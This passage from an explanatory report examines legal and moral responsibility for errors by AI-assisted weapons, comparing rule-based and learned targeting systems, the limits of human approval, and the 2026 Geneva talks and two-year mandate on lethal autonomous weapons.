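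This second defence may fit learned weapons less well. A specification that requires 95% accuracy on a set of photographs doesn't define which 5% the recogniser may get wrong, so a victim's lawyer could argue that the government never approved the error that killed someone. The argument is untested, and the combat rule would probably defeat most such claims anyway. Developers can therefore deserve blame for careless work but face little legal risk from foreign victims' lawsuits in American courts.

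### Written rules and learned behaviour compared

Machine learning changes some parts of an inquiry much more than others.

| Question | Rule-based system | Learned system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authored the behaviour? | The people who wrote and approved the conditions | Nobody wrote it, but people chose the data, labels, reward and threshold | Kind |
| Can an investigator read it? | Yes, though a large program may take months | Only partly; experiments can suggest what the model relied on | Kind |
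| Can an investigator replay it? | Yes, with the same code and inputs | Yes, with the same model, inputs and settings | Degree |
| Could people foresee it? | Often, but bad inputs and unusual combinations cause surprises | As an error rate in familiar conditions, and poorly in new ones | Degree |
| How do engineers correct it? | They rewrite the condition and test again | They change the data, labels or reward, retrain, and test far more widely | Degree |
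| Does it change after fielding? | When someone updates it | Usually only when someone updates it, though some designs keep learning | Degree, except for designs that keep learning |
| What evidence does an inquiry need? | The rules, the inputs, the display and the crew's actions | The same types of record, plus the saved model, training data, label definitions and test results | Degree |

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that weapons built on modern AI need their own regulations because such weapons are opaque, can behave differently with new inputs and can get worse after deployment. It contrasts them with the Harpy, an Israeli munition from the late 1980s that homes in on radar transmitters and behaves predictably.

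They are right about opacity, but their other two differences are less clear-cut. A model with fixed parameters does not change in the field, and its performance usually falls because the world around it has changed. The same can happen to a written rule, as it did with Patriot's criteria when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The Harpy is also a very simple rule-based weapon, whereas a large air-defence program can contain so many interacting conditions that nobody foresees all their effects.

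When a written rule sets the condition for attack, investigators can ask who approved that line of code and whether a careful reader would have seen the fault. A learned system has no such line, so they have to ask who approved the training and testing, and whether a careful tester would have found the fault.

Investigators can sometimes answer that second question with a saved copy of the model. Suppose the weapon has attacked an ambulance, and the saved model misclassifies 60 of 300 other ambulances in similar conditions. At that 20% error rate, a test on 30 ambulances would have had a more than 99% chance of revealing the problem, so failing to run one would be strong evidence of negligence. If the error rate were 1 in 1,000, the same test would have had only about a 3% chance of revealing it, and the developer would have a much better excuse.

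Fault is harder to prove when a system has no readable rules, but it can still be proved. Armies can make this easier by having a named official sign the label definitions, the reward and the test plan, all of which people write and investigators can read.

### Whether human approval settles the matter

The US government responds to worries about responsibility by saying that people make the decisions. In the CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". A Pentagon official told CNN that "the human operator and the chain of command" are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. The official also said that a human had always been in the loop when the department used autonomous capabilities, although Directive 3000.09 does not require this.

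The Pentagon is right that an officer can't escape responsibility by blaming the system. But that doesn't establish that the officer had a fair chance to notice the error. Someone who approves a target may have had an hour, a full intelligence file and the freedom to say no. Or they may have had only 20 seconds, as one officer who used Lavender described, which is too little time to really examine the attack they are approving.

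Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that an inquiry into the bombing of the school at Minab would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system involved. The answer depends on what the commander knew about the system's errors, how old its data were and how much time there was to check. That time may be short. Retired General Michael Kurilla, a former head of US Central Command, said the command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours.

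In the article on Lavender, Andersin recommends giving commanders more technical training and enough time to verify the targets an algorithm generates. For example, a commander who doesn't know that a facial recognition "match" is only a probability above a chosen threshold may treat it as a fact.

Witnesses raised similar concerns at the congressional hearing of 16 September 2026, where Mysyshyn warned against relying on an approval button. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes experts as divided over whether existing law can deal with military AI. Military Times reported that Chapa wanted officials to ask what statistical inference lies behind a system's output, how the system can fail and whether anyone can audit it later.

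Chapa's questions would make approval more meaningful and help identify who else may be responsible. If an operator asks how often the system mistakes ambulances for military trucks and nobody has measured it, the people who fielded the system have failed as well. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

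Human approval identifies one operator who may have to answer for an attack, but it doesn't show that the operator deserves all the blame, or any of it. To judge that, an inquiry would need the record of what the operator saw and did, and would have to find out what happened to operators who rejected too many of the system's recommendations.

### The Geneva talks on new rules

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

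A Group of Governmental Experts spent three years drafting "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). It officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript, the chair proposed that evening to "stop the clock", and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

The elements describe these weapons by their ability to identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The chair explained that if a weapon can do this, the purpose for which a state designed it doesn't matter. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as an enemy formation, and a category such as "tanks", within which the weapon picks its own targets. A weapon that chooses within a category falls under the description.

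Under this approach, a rule-based weapon and a learned one count equally if they can do the same thing. It would probably exclude software that recommends targets for a person to approve, such as Lavender or Maven. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead propose criteria that cover machine learning used to advise on lethal force, with or without human oversight, but leave out simpler autonomous weapons.

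The adopted elements state that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law of war, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). They also restrict systems that can't comply with that law. But the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). This is compatible with the US position that humans make the decisions, since a government can follow a practice and still refuse to make it an obligation. But without that obligation, victims can't hold the government to the practice.

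States also read the words "control" and "judgement" differently. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye stated that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that the text would not prohibit a weapon from acting by itself within limits a person had authorised beforehand.

The elements' provisions on testing became weaker. The July draft required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) linked those requirements to the ban on indiscriminate attacks and to a paragraph that prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text drops all four terms, along with references to design and development, and blames changes demanded by states including Russia and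 the United States. Legal reviews remained in the text, though Türkiye said that each state would carry them out according to its own obligations.

Dropping "traceable" matters most for an inquiry, because without records it may be impossible to show why a learned weapon attacked. Dropping "design and development" draws attention away from the stage when people choose the labels and rewards. States' existing duties to review weapons and take precautions remain, but victims and investigators now have less in the elements to cite.

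*Box V* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, noted with approval that under the draft governments discussed in March, responsibility cannot pass to machines. The CCW's members had already accepted this principle in 2019. It excludes the defence that a machine made the decision, but it doesn't establish which person or institution must answer when several had a part in the harm.

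### The two-year mandate of November 2026

The experts' report went to a CCW review conference that ran from 16 November to early on 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules before the conference began. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries supported legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

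Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. By about 2 a.m., supporters had given up a commitment to a binding treaty and offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but other accounts confirm the dispute over "negotiate" and the weaker result.

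The conference gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the work would clarify which weapons the law of war can prohibit and which ones states can regulate instead, Yeni Şafak reports.

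Russia and the United States both argue that existing law is sufficient. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but credited American delegates with looking for a compromise. It lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. It also says European and NATO states had expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, so some governments' positions may have been less firm than either description suggests.

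Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, requires precautions and makes states responsible for their armed forces. But it is much less specific about how an army should test a learned weapon, what records it must keep or how high an error rate it may accept. A prosecution or a claim for compensation is likely to fail on those points. New rules could settle them without changing who may lawfully be attacked.

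The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. In a second text, it also recommends banning those that target people directly and limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. That would rule out houses, even though a house can become a lawful target if fighters use it as a headquarters. These limits would keep autonomous weapons mostly to the kinds of target on which armies can test them properly. They would not cover a program that puts people on a list for an officer to approve.

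Supporters of a treaty may now pursue one outside the CCW. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, and the Assembly doesn't need consensus. Governments have gone outside the CCW before, when they agreed a separate ban on cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia never joined that treaty, and both still keep the weapons it prohibits.
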